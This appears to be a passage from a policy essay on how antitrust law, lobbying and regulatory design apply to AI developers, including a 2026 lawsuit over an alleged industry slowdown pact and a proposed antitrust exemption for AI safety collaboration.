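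Human professionals face a related limit when they use a licensing board against AI. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board is open to antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. A board of practicing accountants that ordered an AI service to close might be open to the same kind of claims.

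### Agreements with unions

A union may ask every employer for the same wage, but under the Pennington decision it loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose that wage on others. If the AI-heavy insurer promised to pay its few claims workers $6 more an hour, and the union promised in return to demand the same raise from human-staffed competitors, both the insurer and the union could be liable. They could still lawfully ask Congress together for a higher minimum wage.

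A bargain between large firms and a union to raise smaller rivals' labor costs is difficult to prove. The small mines in Pennington eventually lost for lack of clear proof, though South-East Coal won its similar case. AI-based businesses with hardly any employees would also have little to offer a union.

### European competition law

The European Union has no exact equivalent of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, but its courts also protect most lobbying and litigation. In *ITT Promedia v Commission* (1998), the EU's General Court accepted that a dominant company's lawsuit could be illegal if it served only to harass its opponent and formed part of a plan to eliminate competition, which is close to the American test for sham lawsuits.

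EU law has been stricter than American law about misleading officials. The drug company AstraZeneca gave patent offices misleading information that helped it extend its protection against generic drugs, and in 2012 the EU's highest court upheld a €52.5 million fine. American courts also punish some fraud on the patent office but are more tolerant of false statements in politics. A dominant AI developer could therefore risk more in Europe by misleading an agency that issued licenses based largely on what applicants told it.

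### Can AI developers agree to slow down?

Developers can ask Congress to slow them all down, but they may break the law if they privately agree to slow down. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2026, alleging such an agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to an alleged agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, but not to the companies slowing down individually or seeking regulation.

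The complaint relies on public statements instead of leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that it treats Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development as an offer and the other executives' approving replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and Lehane confirmed the next day that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But executives can praise an essay without promising to delay a product, and the companies may have discussed safety methods without discussing release dates.

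If AI developers defended limits on competition by arguing that racing to release models is dangerous, a court might reject that defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

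#### The proposed exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give developers more protection from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill the same day. Congress had not enacted the act's exemption by mid-November. Senators had also tried to attach a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

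The bill would let companies share information and assistance on certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction, the theft of models by hostile states, and AI that people cannot control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse overall.

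Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the safety case for the proposal. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and company lawyers discourage researchers from contacting their counterparts elsewhere. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify the distillation of their models, but not how to counter it. The article is not neutral, because the people who wrote it helped develop the proposal. Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that once companies can coordinate legally, they lose their excuse for staying silent about threats.

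Critics say an antitrust exemption could let AI developers act as a cartel. If a developer sells 100 million tasks a month at $3 each, and a competitor's next model would force its price down to $2, each month the two agree to delay that model is worth $100 million to the first developer, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse." Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

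Parts of the bill support the critics' concern. Its ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets refers only to the clause on sharing information, not to the one on agreed delays. A price-fixing deal would still fail the requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose, but a delay can raise prices without any agreement about them. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay, and companies must notify the Justice Department but need not wait for its approval. The notice would stay secret, so a start-up or customer harmed by the delay might never learn of it. An earlier version, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission as well.

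Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already gives companies more room to cooperate than others in the debate suggest. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The Mercatus Center points out that an existing law also limits damages against research ventures that properly notify the government.

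Just Security replies that reviews often take months and that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or states. The subscribers' lawsuit supports this, since federal guidance could not have prevented it. Congress faced the same problem with cybersecurity. Agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. That precedent is a good argument for the clause on sharing information but a weak one for agreed delays, because warning a competitor about a hacker does not keep a product off the market.

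### Customers, workers and voters

A developer that lobbied to make labor more expensive would be acting against the interests of many of its customers. For an accounting firm whose fifty bookkeepers serve 20 clients each, the review rule would add $80 a month per client, or $80,000 in total. If the firm learned that its AI supplier had campaigned for the rule, it could switch to another developer. Only the developer that lobbied would lose customers over the rule, even though every AI developer would benefit from it.

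Workers are a less certain obstacle. The rule would increase the paid time for each client from eight hours to ten, so bookkeepers as a group would have more work unless 20% or more of their clients left. They might therefore support the rule, even though it would make them easier to replace later. The coal miners' union made a similar trade when it accepted fewer jobs in return for higher wages. Workers are more likely to resist a rule that adds unpaid paperwork or expensive training.

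Technology companies can also lose even when they are well organized. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A second attempt, through the defense bill, stalled that December. Both attempts were meant to reduce regulation, so their failure does not show how Congress would treat a request for a costly rule. Companies might find it easier to win a rule that sounded protective, as the bootleggers did.

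AI developers will probably also face closer scrutiny. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight after the Democrats' gains in November. It advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. An investigation could uncover internal documents about lobbying, which would provide the evidence of intent that is usually missing.

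Developers also disagree about which rules they want, including on open models and state laws, and even a rule that favored large companies might not unite them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, criticized the "aggressive" audits in a federal proposal. The group argued that the audits would endanger trade secrets, even though its members could afford them far more easily than start-ups could. The Trump administration's positions conflict too. The president said strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that his administration sees the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a way to keep competitors out.

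### Rules that burden competitors less

Lawmakers can reduce a rule's unequal burden through its design, though each method has drawbacks.

#### Size thresholds

Exempting small companies from a regulation removes most of the disadvantage that its fixed costs cause them, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines this effect using French data from 1995 to 2007. Many French labor laws apply once a company has 50 employees, and far more companies reported 49 employees than 50. The paper estimates that these laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor and reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, mainly because wages could not fall enough to offset the cost. Workers lost the most, while small companies gained the most.

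Some of the French companies may only have appeared to stay small. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues (2022) compared companies' own reports with payroll records and found much less clustering below 50 employees in the payroll records, apparently because many companies had underreported their staff. That would make the economic damage smaller, but it would also mean the law failed to cover companies it was meant to cover.

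A revenue threshold distorts growth more when the duties above it are expensive. Suppose a law costs an AI developer $2 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million, and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. The developer needs another $10 million in revenue to cover the cost, so it has reason to hold back only if it expects revenue between $500 million and $510 million. If the law cost $100 million a year, that range would extend to $1 billion. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would reduce the problem. California counts affiliates' revenue toward its threshold, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by splitting up the company.

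#### Duties scaled to risk

A rule can instead demand more where the possible harm is greater. The best evidence comes from medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), the economist Parker Rogers studied types of device that the US Food and Drug Administration had moved to a less strict category. Afterward, more companies entered the market, prices fell, and innovation increased, especially among small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase.

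But the agency had years of experience with those devices before it relaxed the rules, whereas an AI model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. Scaling rules by risk also does not help a small company whose product is risky. For example, a start-up that sells hiring software in Europe still has to pay for a quality management system.

#### Shared compliance tools

A government can also lower compliance costs directly by supplying software, test data or advice. A free tool for the two-hour review, for example, would remove the AI service's advantage.

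Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which young companies test products on real customers under supervision and with help from officials. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining. The study compared companies that joined at different times, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the result reflects the regulator choosing the most promising ones. It did not measure compliance costs. The EU AI Act requires similar sandboxes for AI and gives small companies priority.

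Officials cannot closely supervise every start-up, and whoever writes a shared tool can shape the market. For instance, a large developer that supplied the official safety test could design it to suit its own models.

#### Lobbying disclosure

Federal lobbying reports would be more useful if companies had to state which side they took on each bill and publish the wording they proposed. Colorado already requires lobbyists to disclose their positions. In California, people had to rely on public letters to learn which developers opposed SB 1047. Disclosure rules could also require companies that submit AI-written comments to say who paid for them.

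Disclosure would reveal a company's position but would not stop it from getting the rule it wants, and stricter requirements can lead to more unreported lobbying. After Congress tightened the federal disclosure rules in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists fell from almost 15,000 to about 12,000 over several years. The Center for Responsive Politics, a research group, found that almost half of the lobbyists who stopped reporting any activity in 2012 still worked for the same employers.
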